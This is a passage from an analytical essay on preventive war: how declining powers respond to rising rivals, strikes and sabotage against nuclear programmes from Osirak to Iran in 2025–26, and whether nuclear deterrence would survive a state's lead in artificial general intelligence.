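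The Soviet Union instead retreated. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, made one-sided concessions in arms talks, announced a cut of half a million troops in 1988 and completed the army's withdrawal from Afghanistan by February 1989. Later that year he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. In 1990, with more than 400,000 troops still in East Germany, he accepted a reunited Germany inside NATO, the Western military alliance.

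MacDonald and Parent's reasoning fits the Soviet decline well, because no war in Europe could have repaired the Soviet economy. Yet according to Ma, their data classify the Soviet Union in 1987 and Britain in 1946 as unusually belligerent for declining powers, though neither launched a preventive war. Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan in 1987, and the same decline would have looked very different if measured two years later. Statistics on the years around a single date can therefore badly misdescribe how a state responds to decline.

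American policy may have helped. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, wanted the Russians to stay behind, but "not so far behind that they become desperate and dangerous". The Federalist takes these words from a book by the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson.

### When rising states help and when they prey

A declining state's reason to fight depends on what it expects the rising state to do. In the bargaining model, the rising state takes everything its new strength allows. But Shifrinson (2018) argues in *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations* that real rising states sometimes support a declining state to get its help against another state.

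He expects support if other great powers threaten the rising state and the declining one is well placed to help, could recover, and has people at home who favour cooperation. How far the rising state goes depends on the declining state's military strength. If the declining state is not useful as a partner but can still do serious damage, the rising state will weaken it slowly. If it is both useless and weak, the rising state will try to push it out of the ranks of the great powers. His main examples are American policies:

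| | Declining state's forces are strong | Declining state's forces are weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful as a partner** | Limited support (Britain, 1945–46) | Full support (Britain, from 1947) |
| **Not useful as a partner** | Slow weakening (Soviet Union, 1983–89) | All-out pressure short of war (Soviet Union, 1990) |

In 1945 and 1946 the United States haggled over a loan to Britain and refused a formal alliance. After British military power collapsed early in 1947, it gave Britain $3.2 billion of the $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid for rebuilding Europe, and then joined it in NATO. By contrast, it hardened its policy toward the Soviet Union after the revolutions of 1989 undermined the Soviet position in eastern Europe. American officials pressed for a united Germany in NATO and opposed any new security system that would preserve Soviet influence. President George H. W. Bush also turned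 down Gorbachev's request for a loan of $15–20 billion. The administration eased the pressure in 1991 because it feared a chaotic collapse and loose nuclear weapons.

If Shifrinson is right about 1990, the United States took more from the Soviet Union as soon as it could. That is much of what bargaining theory says a declining state should fight to avoid, yet the Soviet Union had not attacked while it was stronger. But Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked on the policy in the White House, say that Bush was trying to help Gorbachev succeed and that public pressure in the two Germanies drove events. Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, adds that the memoranda Shifrinson relies on usually came from officials below the president and may not show what Bush wanted. Zelikow and Rice have an obvious interest in the kinder account, but even in their version the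 Soviet Union lost a great deal of influence.

Shifrinson's claim that Stalin also supported Britain after 1945 is weaker. Larson points out that Stalin demanded a share of Italy's former colonies in the Mediterranean, which Britain had dominated. Stacie Goddard, reviewing the book in the same roundtable, objects that a declining state's usefulness seems to depend partly on who governs it, which should not matter in a theory based on material power.

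The theory also complicates the advice to retrench. A declining state can safely cut its forces if its rising rival wants it as a partner, and it may even get more help by doing so. If the rival has no use for it, the declining state's forces keep the pressure moderate, and cutting them invites harsher pressure. A rising state's support doesn't always keep the peace, either. Shifrinson's other example of such support is Germany's backing for Austria-Hungary before the First World War.

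### Were these the easy cases?

Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) found that Britain is the declining power in six of MacDonald and Parent's 16 cases, and Germany is the rising power in eight. The high rate of retrenchment may therefore reflect Britain's position as a rich island with a strong navy as much as the behavior of declining powers in general. The reviewer also suspected that losing first place is different from slipping from third to fifth, because the leading state sets many of the rules. Only three of the cases date from after 1945, and the United States is not the declining power in any of them.

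The deepest declines studied closely were also the least reassuring. Russia after 1903 and France after 1925 both retrenched less than the theory predicts, and Ma notes that both suffered major failures. Neither started a preventive war, so these cases weaken the claim that retrenchment works more than they weaken the claim that declining states avoid war.

Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, accepts the book's main argument but not its use of economic output to measure decline. By that measure, China did not decline during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, an attempt at rapid industrialisation that caused a famine. China responded to that setback by becoming more aggressive, breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, it instead sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow would rather collect the periods when a country's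 leaders argued about decline. He thinks the book's argument would hold even with three times as many cases, but nobody has counted them.

His most damaging example is Germany before 1914. Its economy was not losing rank, so it counts as a rising power in the data, which leave out its fear of Russia. Yet in Copeland's theory it was the declining state. A study that counts states as declining only after they drop in the rankings will miss leaders who attack to avoid the drop.

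German leaders were frightened partly by Russia's recovery. After losing to Japan in 1905, Russia pulled back in East Asia, settled its quarrels with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. By 1912 its revival had astonished Europe, and Russia began a military programme due to finish in 1917. Zelikow thinks Russia's new confidence and the German fears it raised helped turn the crisis of July 1914 into a war, though he doesn't think Germany's chancellor was planning a preventive war early that month.

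## When do sabotage, sanctions and limited strikes take the place of war?

A declining state can adjust to its rival's growth by retrenching. It can also try to slow that growth by cutting off goods the rival needs, sabotaging its equipment or bombing a key site. Most of the evidence on such measures comes from attempts to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. These attempts are the closest historical parallel to an attack on a rival's AI programme, because the target is a technology and not an army.

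### How slowing a rival can prevent a war

In bargaining theory, war follows when a rival's power would grow too much in a single step. If the declining state can make that step smaller, even without stopping its rival's growth completely, a peaceful deal becomes possible again. In the first case of the earlier worked example, the declining state's chance of winning fell from 60 to 30 percent. Sanctions or sabotage that kept it above about 53 percent would have prevented the war.

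*Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) models sanctions as a tool of military containment that can smooth out a power shift which would otherwise lead to preventive war. It also discusses two cases in which governments imposed sanctions to destroy a rival's military capability. If the model is right, it is a mistake to judge sanctions only by whether the target changes its policy, since they can keep a rival weak for years without changing its behaviour.

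Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, a summary of the article, reports that moderate sanctions make war less likely but weak or very destructive ones can make it more likely. Weak sanctions leave the power shift almost as large as before. Very destructive ones probably give the target its own reason to fight early, because it is losing strength quickly.

Containment also costs something every year. In the worked example, war costs the declining state 20 percent of the prize. Sanctions that stopped the power shift completely would be better than war only if they cost that state less than 6 percent of the prize in each period. The political scientist Andrew Coe has modelled wars that start because peace has become more expensive than fighting, and he attributes the Iraq War of 2003 to the cost of staying armed.

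A raid that delays a rival's first nuclear weapon by three years does not shrink the eventual jump in power. The delay is still useful if the rival's government might change in the meantime, or if the attacker can use the time to improve its defences. But Levy thinks that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefits may be too brief to justify the risk.

### Which nuclear programmes rivals attacked

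*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. It covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

For the period up to 2000, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* names nine nuclear programmes in countries that, by his account, did not yet have the bomb. Other states attacked three of them (Germany's, Iraq's and Iran's) and seriously considered attacking the other six (Israel's, China's, South Africa's, India's, Pakistan's and North Korea's). Some of the six came close to being attacked. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

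Most attacks on nuclear programmes took place during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombers set back its production by a few months in 1943. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s. Such raids provide evidence about how well bombing works, but little about whether a nuclear programme can cause a war.

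According to *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a state was more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program, or consider doing so, if the two had fought before, if the rival was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. These conditions concern what the rival might do with a bomb rather than how much the bomb would shift power. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons, for example, but Israel did not bomb its facilities, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. This fits Levy's view that the motive for preventive war depends on how likely a later war is.

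Other researchers reran the code on the original data in 2020 and got the same estimate for past conflict that Fuhrmann and Kreps had. That rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the finding on new cases. The attacks since 2000, on Iraq, Syria and Iran, all fit the pattern, but North Korea fits it too and nobody has attacked it. The three factors are therefore better at identifying states at risk than at predicting which of them a rival will attack.

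Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation deterred attackers. This is hard to reconcile with some of the cases in Fuhrmann's survey. The United States decided against bombing China and North Korea, partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and India decided against attacking Kahuta, partly because it feared condemnation. Perhaps a sense of threat leads governments to consider an attack, and the likely consequences matter mainly when they decide whether to go ahead. A study that combines the two stages would then understate how much those consequences deter attacks.

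### From Osirak to Stuxnet

The table compares the best-known attempts to stop a nuclear programme, including two in which no attack took place.

| Case | Aim | Means | Delay | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Destroy the Osirak reactor | Israeli air raid | Reactor lost; effect on the wider programme disputed | None at the time |
| China, 1960–64 | Prevent a first nuclear test | US officials considered force but did not use it | None | None |
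| North Korea, 1994 | Stop plutonium production | Possible US strike, then a deal | Production frozen; first test in 2006 | None |
| Iraq, 2003 | Remove suspected weapons and the government | US-led invasion | None, since no active programme existed | Armed resistance and a long insurgency |
| Iran, around 2010 | Slow uranium enrichment | Stuxnet, a computer worm | Disputed; at most about two years | Probably cyberattacks |
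| Iran, June 2025 | Stop uranium enrichment | Israeli and US air strikes | Three plants wrecked; length of delay unknown | Missile attacks on Israel and a US base |
| Iran, 2026 | Several, including limits on enrichment | Air war, then a naval blockade | Unknown | Attacks on US allies and shipping |

Israel's raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back, though it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the Gulf War ten years later. The raid destroyed what many people considered the centrepiece of the Iraqi programme, but Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Some of its nuclear sites survived the American bombing in 1991 because the United States did not know about them. The Belfer Center warns that a raid can drive a programme underground and give other countries a false sense of security.

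In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that was not yet operating, and Syria did not retaliate. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was close to building a bomb, and each would have depended on one main facility to do so. An attack that early is more likely to succeed, but the attacker also has the weakest evidence of a threat at that stage. Iran had many more facilities by the time Fuhrmann wrote, which made it a much harder target.

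President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese nuclear bomb. His officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons or sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States did neither, and China tested a bomb in 1964. No lesser measure took the place of war in this case, and the United States accepted the power shift it had feared.

North Korea in 1994 is a better example of a substitute for war. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said of the North's plutonium programme that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The crisis ended with a freeze on plutonium production, which reduced the expected shift in power, at least for a few years. The two sides bargained over the growth of North Korea's power, which Fearon's model assumes they cannot do.

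Sanctions and inspections in Iraq had already done much of what the 2003 invasion was meant to achieve. Five months before the invasion, *Winning Without War* (Cortright, Lopez and Millar, 2002) argued that UN inspectors had dismantled most of Iraq's prohibited weapons and that the arms embargo was stopping it from rebuilding. *Preemption in Iraq* (2003), by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, acknowledged that preventive wars were rare, and for good reason, but argued that Saddam Hussein took reckless risks and was almost certainly still developing prohibited weapons.

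After the invasion it became clear that Cortright and colleagues had been right about the weapons. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, attribute Western governments' mistake to uncertainty. They argue that when inspectors returned to Iraq after almost four years away, their findings were too ambiguous for those governments to reasonably conclude that the programmes had ended. If they are right, containment can prevent a war only if the state that fears decline can tell that containment is working. But Levy describes the nuclear threat as the main rationale American leaders gave for the war, which may not be why they chose it.

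A state can use sabotage to weaken a rival without openly attacking it. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Some analysts think it set Iran back by up to two years, and others think it made little difference. American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on US banks, which may have been retaliation. Governments have also killed scientists. According to an article published by Georgia Tech, scientists in nine national programmes have come under attack, and ten Iranian scientists were killed between 2007 and the June 2025 war.

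The political scientist Karl Mueller notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage. Iran's enrichment programme, for example, recovered from the Stuxnet cyberattack and kept growing. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying with it, and Iran later went well beyond the limits.

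### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

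The two governments argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had censured Iran for failing to cooperate the day before the first strikes. But it said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. The strikes were therefore clearly preventive, in the sense that they were aimed at what Iran could soon do, whether or not it had decided to do it.

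*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew, although it had hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it. Iranian leaders had realised that showing off the programme could invite an attack, and they tried to reduce tensions while quietly advancing their weapons research. Bargaining theory would suggest this approach for a rising state that needs time, but Iran was still attacked.

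The strikes badly damaged the plants but also made the programme harder to watch. Until the bombing, inspectors could visit all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. Two days after the American strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's parliament took the first steps to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, or seen a newer plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared that year. Given what happened in Iraq, this loss of information could make another preventive attack more likely.

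Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) warned that the strikes might push Iran to build a bomb quickly, and that signs of a rush would probably bring further attacks. In February 2026 President Donald Trump said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, this time killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and striking targets across the country. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies in the region and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz.

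The war has killed at least 9,000 people across the region. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and in June signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. Talks continued even then, according to Holland and Alashray's *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026). In September, negotiators discussed reopening the Strait of Hormuz in return for an end to the American blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said in October that Iran would also have to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity.

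None of this has clearly removed the threat that Israel and the United States cited in 2025. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who warn that Iran may still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs. The limited strikes of 2025 delayed a full-scale war by eight months at most and may have helped to cause it.

The war of 2026 is harder to classify than the strikes of 2025. American officials gave several reasons for it, including regime change, Iran's oil and its killing of thousands of protesters. Iran was also unusually weak, since its currency had collapsed and bombing had already wrecked its enrichment plants. Like Frederick the Great in 1740, the attackers may have seen an opportunity. Fear of an Iranian bomb played a part, but it is too early to know whether it was the main cause, which it must be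 to meet Levy's definition of preventive war.

### How the oil embargo pushed Japan towards war

Pressure short of war can also make the target attack. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States and had enough in reserve for perhaps two years. Less than five months later it attacked Pearl Harbor and began seizing the oil-rich colonies of Southeast Asia.

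Japan feared decline before the embargo. As Levy summarises Copeland's argument, Japanese leaders already expected Depression-era trade barriers to cut them off from resources they badly needed. They also knew they could not keep up with the American economy. The embargo turned a slow decline into a fast one, and every month of waiting used up fuel that the navy would need for a war. But Japan already wanted an empire in Asia and might have fought for it eventually, so the embargo helps explain when Japan attacked more than why.

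In the substitution argument, the state that fears decline imposes the sanctions. In 1941 the sanctions made their target, Japan, fear decline while it still had a powerful navy ready to use. A state that is still strong but expects to be much weaker soon is the most dangerous target, so sanctions that stop a rival from growing are safer than sanctions that use up the strength it already has. An embargo on centrifuge parts keeps a state from gaining a weapon, whereas an oil embargo weakens its existing forces each month.

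Mueller also cites Japan as a country that went to war out of desperation. He argues that deterring an attack depends partly on making peace look tolerable, since leaders compare war with the alternative. An embargo should therefore carry less risk of war if the target can get it lifted on terms it can accept. In 1941 the United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, which Japanese leaders considered almost as bad as defeat.

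Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026) reports that Iran was rationing bread and still laying mines when the head of its security council, Mohsen Rezaei, said the country was ready to break the American blockade. Rezaei named American-owned AI data centres in the Gulf as targets. He was threatening retaliation in an existing conflict, which shows that a government under pressure may consider AI infrastructure worth attacking even when it isn't trying to stop the United States from winning an AI race.

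### Have the recent wars made preventive war less rare?

Lindley's best estimate, from data ending in 1997, was about one preventive or preemptive war every eight years. There have been three possible cases in the 29 years since, or about one a decade: the invasion of Iraq and the wars with Iran in June 2025 and 2026. The comparison is rough, because historians may count the two Iranian wars as one, and the first may fall below Lindley's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. But even if all three count, preventive wars have not become more frequent.

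Attacks look less rare if we count nuclear programmes instead of years. Five states without an established nuclear arsenal stand out as suspected proliferators since 1998: Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea. The United States or Israel bombed or invaded three of them. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and North Korea built a bomb. The sample is very small, and these states had unusually hostile relations with the attackers. Still, an attack on a suspected weapons programme does not look like a remote possibility when a much stronger enemy feels threatened by it.

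The attacks have also become deadlier. Before 2025, Fuhrmann acknowledged that raids on nuclear programmes outside existing wars had caused little violence, but warned that this could change. His concern now looks justified, even though much of the killing in 2026 had little to do with nuclear sites.

The attackers in all of these cases were far stronger than their targets. *Unfair fights*, a study of new nuclear powers, argues that preventive conflict becomes more likely as the initial gap in power grows, partly because war does less damage to the stronger side. It also argues that power transitions between states of similar strength are not especially dangerous. Levy, by contrast, had doubted that an overwhelmingly stronger state would feel threatened enough to attack. If *Unfair fights* is right, the attacks on Iraq and Iran are poor evidence that a great power would attack a rival of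 similar strength.

A bomb would have made Iraq or Iran much harder to coerce, but it would not have let either overtake the United States. Neither country could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. No state has bombed North Korea's nuclear facilities since its first nuclear test in 2006.

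## Have nuclear weapons ruled out preventive war between great powers?

North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to hold off a determined great power. North Korea is now fairly safe from invasion because its nuclear weapons could destroy some of the invader's cities. James Fearon, who developed the commitment-problem model, gives this example in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A state that nobody can conquer has less to fear from falling behind, and so has less reason to start a preventive war.

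A state has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. The superpowers spread their weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles to ensure this. An attacker could then lose its cities even if it won every battle, because the defender can launch missiles without first defeating the attacker's army.

This means a state that attacks now would risk far greater losses. In the earlier worked example, losses worth about half the prize were enough to prevent war, and losing several major cities could easily exceed that. Waiting also becomes less dangerous. A declining state with a secure arsenal may lose influence and markets, but its rival can't then march on its capital.

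Both effects depend on the weapons surviving a first strike. If a rival is still a few years from having a secure arsenal, a state has a reason to attack early, because an attack it could make today without ruinous retaliation may soon be suicidal. The United States was in that position with the Soviet Union after 1945, and the Soviet Union was in it with China in 1969.

### The American debate, 1945 to 1954

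The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, and everyone expected the monopoly to end. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008) names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a case for acting before it did. Gentile (2000) writes in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that American strategy in the late 1940s aimed to win a war rather than deter one, and that airpower theorists thought bombing would work much better if the United States attacked first. No defence could stop every bomber, so it made sense to destroy enemy bombers on the ground.

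The argument became public in August 1950, when the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested that the United States should consider starting a war for the sake of peace. Days later the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. President Harry Truman disowned the idea and silenced his officials, but Time's *Background For War* reported that ordinary Americans kept talking about it.

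Marc Trachtenberg's study of these years, *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), is named for the American nuclear lead, which lost value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He found that preventive thinking was surprisingly widespread in the American government and lasted until late 1954. A roundtable from the review forum H-Diplo/ISSF lists this among his main arguments because many scholars had thought the impulse was much weaker.

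The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons before 1949, so they can't explain why Truman held back from attacking it until then. The better explanation is that an attack would probably have failed. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic strikes on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe in the meantime. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them, while the Soviet Union could reach America only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. Even so, *NSC 68* (1950), a secret review of American strategy, concluded that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender or stop it from dominating most of Eurasia.

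The same review said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, gives this repugnance more weight. He notes that Truman called the bomb "an awful responsibility" and argues that leading officials deliberately worked to establish a tradition of not using it. Moral reluctance may well have kept presidents from looking harder for a workable plan. But Truman never had to choose between his conscience and an easy victory, so his restraint doesn't show whether moral reluctance alone would have stopped him.

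Dwight Eisenhower's presidency is a better test, because by 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 bombs and an attack looked more feasible. His letter that year about the cost of deterrence suggests he took the argument for preventive war seriously. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a greater threat. Eisenhower turned it down, and by the end of the year official policy ruled out preventive war.

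Eisenhower doubted that victory over the Soviet Union would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a ruined and starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By then the Soviet Union could also have done terrible damage to America's European allies and some damage to the United States. He relied instead on the threat of what his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called "massive retaliatory power", as Claremont Review of Books' *A New Look at the New Look* recounts.

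Restraint therefore continued, but for different reasons. An attack looked unlikely to succeed in the 1940s, and by the time success looked more likely, the expected harm from war had risen. The policy of 1954 also did not stop officials from considering preventive war. Times Higher Education's *The Cold War and After*, a review of a later book by Trachtenberg, reports his view that the Kennedy administration actively considered it during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

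### Soviet threats against China in 1969

Five years after China's first nuclear test, the CIA estimated that the country had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all vulnerable to a first strike. Mao Zedong said that China was in a sense still a non-nuclear power. The Soviet Union was far stronger and could expect its advantage to shrink.

The crisis began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a worthless island in the Ussuri River. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, argues that Mao meant the attack to deter Soviet aggression, but Soviet leaders took it as proof of hostility and struck back with tanks, aircraft and rockets. They then combined offers of talks with nuclear threats. Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin reminded listeners that China had nothing to match Soviet missiles, and in June Soviet bomber crews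 practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites.

On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Burr (2001), who published the American record of the conversation, notes that the United States had sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The State Department told President Richard Nixon that the chance of a Soviet strike was below fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly.

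Mao had dismissed the broadcasts, but he took the threat seriously after the CIA's director told reporters on 27 August that Moscow was asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. In September China agreed to talks, which Gerson considers a rare success for nuclear threats. Even so, Chinese leaders convinced themselves three times that autumn that a surprise attack was imminent, once because they suspected that the Soviet negotiators' plane would carry nuclear weapons. Most of them left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on alert for the only time in its history.

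How close the Soviet Union came to attacking China is still uncertain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister wanted to use nuclear weapons on a huge scale, but that another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned this would mean world war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* cites American intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike. Gerson finds no evidence that they seriously considered a nuclear strike, though they may have given more thought to conventional bombing. He thinks the threats were mainly meant to get China to negotiate.

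China's nuclear weapons probably played only a small part in the outcome. Most Soviet military specialists expected a first strike to destroy them, though nobody in Moscow could be sure it would destroy them all. Soviet leaders feared a long ground war against a country of 700 million people. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told his Soviet counterpart that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end. American analysts also argued that bombing could not remove the threat permanently, since China could rebuild. The Soviet Union accepted China's growing power, as the United States had accepted the Soviet Union's.

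The crisis also shows that nuclear weapons don't stop nuclear states from fighting each other. China attacked a vastly superior nuclear power, and Gerson found that the nuclear balance had little apparent influence on its decision.

### Fearon's case that AGI would not disarm a nuclear state

In his chapter, Fearon argues that the first country to build AGI would be unlikely to dominate rivals with nuclear weapons, although forecasts of war over AI often assume it could dominate every other country. To escape retaliation, it would need to destroy a rival's whole arsenal in a first strike or have a near-perfect defence against it. He thinks neither is likely, even with AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include systems far more capable than people.

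To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Decoys would make this harder. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, it would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95 percent chance against each.

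Nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand. It would happen once, against an enemy trying to spoil it, so the attacker couldn't learn from failures the way operators of an airline network do by running it every day. AGI could run better simulations, but they would rest on guesses about things the attacker can't observe, and the attacker's leaders would have trouble telling a good forecast from a misleading one. Fearon also points out that no computer can predict which plan a general will pick by tossing a coin in private.

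The arithmetic is less reassuring if one breakthrough could defeat many weapons at once, for example by disabling the network that carries launch orders. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. The disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Missile defence has a different weakness, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American defences. A state that doubted its missiles would get through could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. American planners worried about bombs on merchant ships in 1950, when the Soviet Union had few other ways to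 reach the United States.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is. Nuclear weapons therefore protect what a state values most, but they give less protection to marginal territory, and Fearon accepts that an early lead in AI might help a country seize some.

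His scepticism is consistent with his own model of war. The model requires a sudden leap in power, and he doubts that getting to AGI first would give a country such a leap over a nuclear-armed rival. He therefore rejects what may be the model's most alarming application.

### Could fear of disarmament still cause a war?

Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite worry. AI might learn to locate submarines and mobile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defence possible, and this could happen very quickly if AI systems speed up their own development. Fearon's argument depends on the threatened state having time to respond. Writing new software may take days, while building a submarine takes years, so an arsenal that could eventually be made secure might be vulnerable until then.

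But the attacker would face delays too. It would have to build and install sensors and interceptors and train people or machines to use them, and its rival would probably notice some of this. The dangerous case is an advance that needs little new hardware, such as software that finds submarines in data from existing sensors or penetrates a command system undetected. Fearon says he doesn't know whether AI could disable an enemy's military networks without warning, though he raises this as a danger to conventional forces.

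A mistaken fear could be dangerous as well. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. In 1969, Chinese leaders relied on very thin evidence to predict three attacks that never came, and responded by preparing their missiles for launch.

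Fear of losing a deterrent is still a poor reason to start a nuclear war, because the rival has its own deterrent and would retaliate. A frightened state has safer options, such as hiding more weapons or building new kinds. It might also attack the rival's AI projects by limited means, the kind of attack that forecasts about AI usually describe. Some defensive measures carry their own risks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

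Fearon expects few leaders to calmly plan a first strike, even if its chances of success improve. He thinks the greater danger is a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A war that started this way would be preemptive, and Betts also considered preemptive war the more likely danger. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without making preventive war much more likely.

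### Why eighty peaceful years prove little

No great power has started a preventive war against another since 1945. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, published after almost 70 years without nuclear use, treats that record as a sign that fears about nuclear weapons are out of proportion. It suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war, but this leaves out China's alert seven years later.

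The record is too short to show much. By Copeland's definition, there were two major wars in the 130 years between the end of the Napoleonic Wars and 1945. If nuclear weapons had changed nothing and such wars had kept occurring at random at that rate, the chance of 80 years without one would be 29 percent. Both superpowers had the means to make their forces secure only from about the early to mid-1960s, and counting from then, the chance of 60 years without a major war is 39 percent. Europe had already gone 99 years without a major war, from 1815 to 1914, before nuclear weapons existed.

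Many things besides nuclear weapons changed after 1945. The United States kept permanent alliances in Europe and Asia, and leaders remembered two world wars. Rivals of similar strength have rarely overtaken a declining nuclear power, so counting each peaceful year as a separate success for deterrence exaggerates how often it has been tested.

The reasons leaders gave are more informative than the number of years without a preventive war, but not all of them support the idea that nuclear weapons deterred war. Truman's planners doubted that they could win, and Soviet leaders in 1969 feared China's army more than its nuclear weapons. The Soviet retreat of 1989 may be the strongest evidence for deterrence. Gorbachev could let eastern Europe go partly because no army was likely to invade a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, however weak its economy became.

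## Do law and moral norms hold leaders back?

In September 1950 President Truman told Americans that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries. His planners also doubted that a preventive war against the Soviet Union would succeed, so it is hard to know how much the principle mattered. Leaders may hold back because they think an attack would be illegal or wrong, or they may cite law and morality to justify a decision made for other reasons.

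### What the law allows

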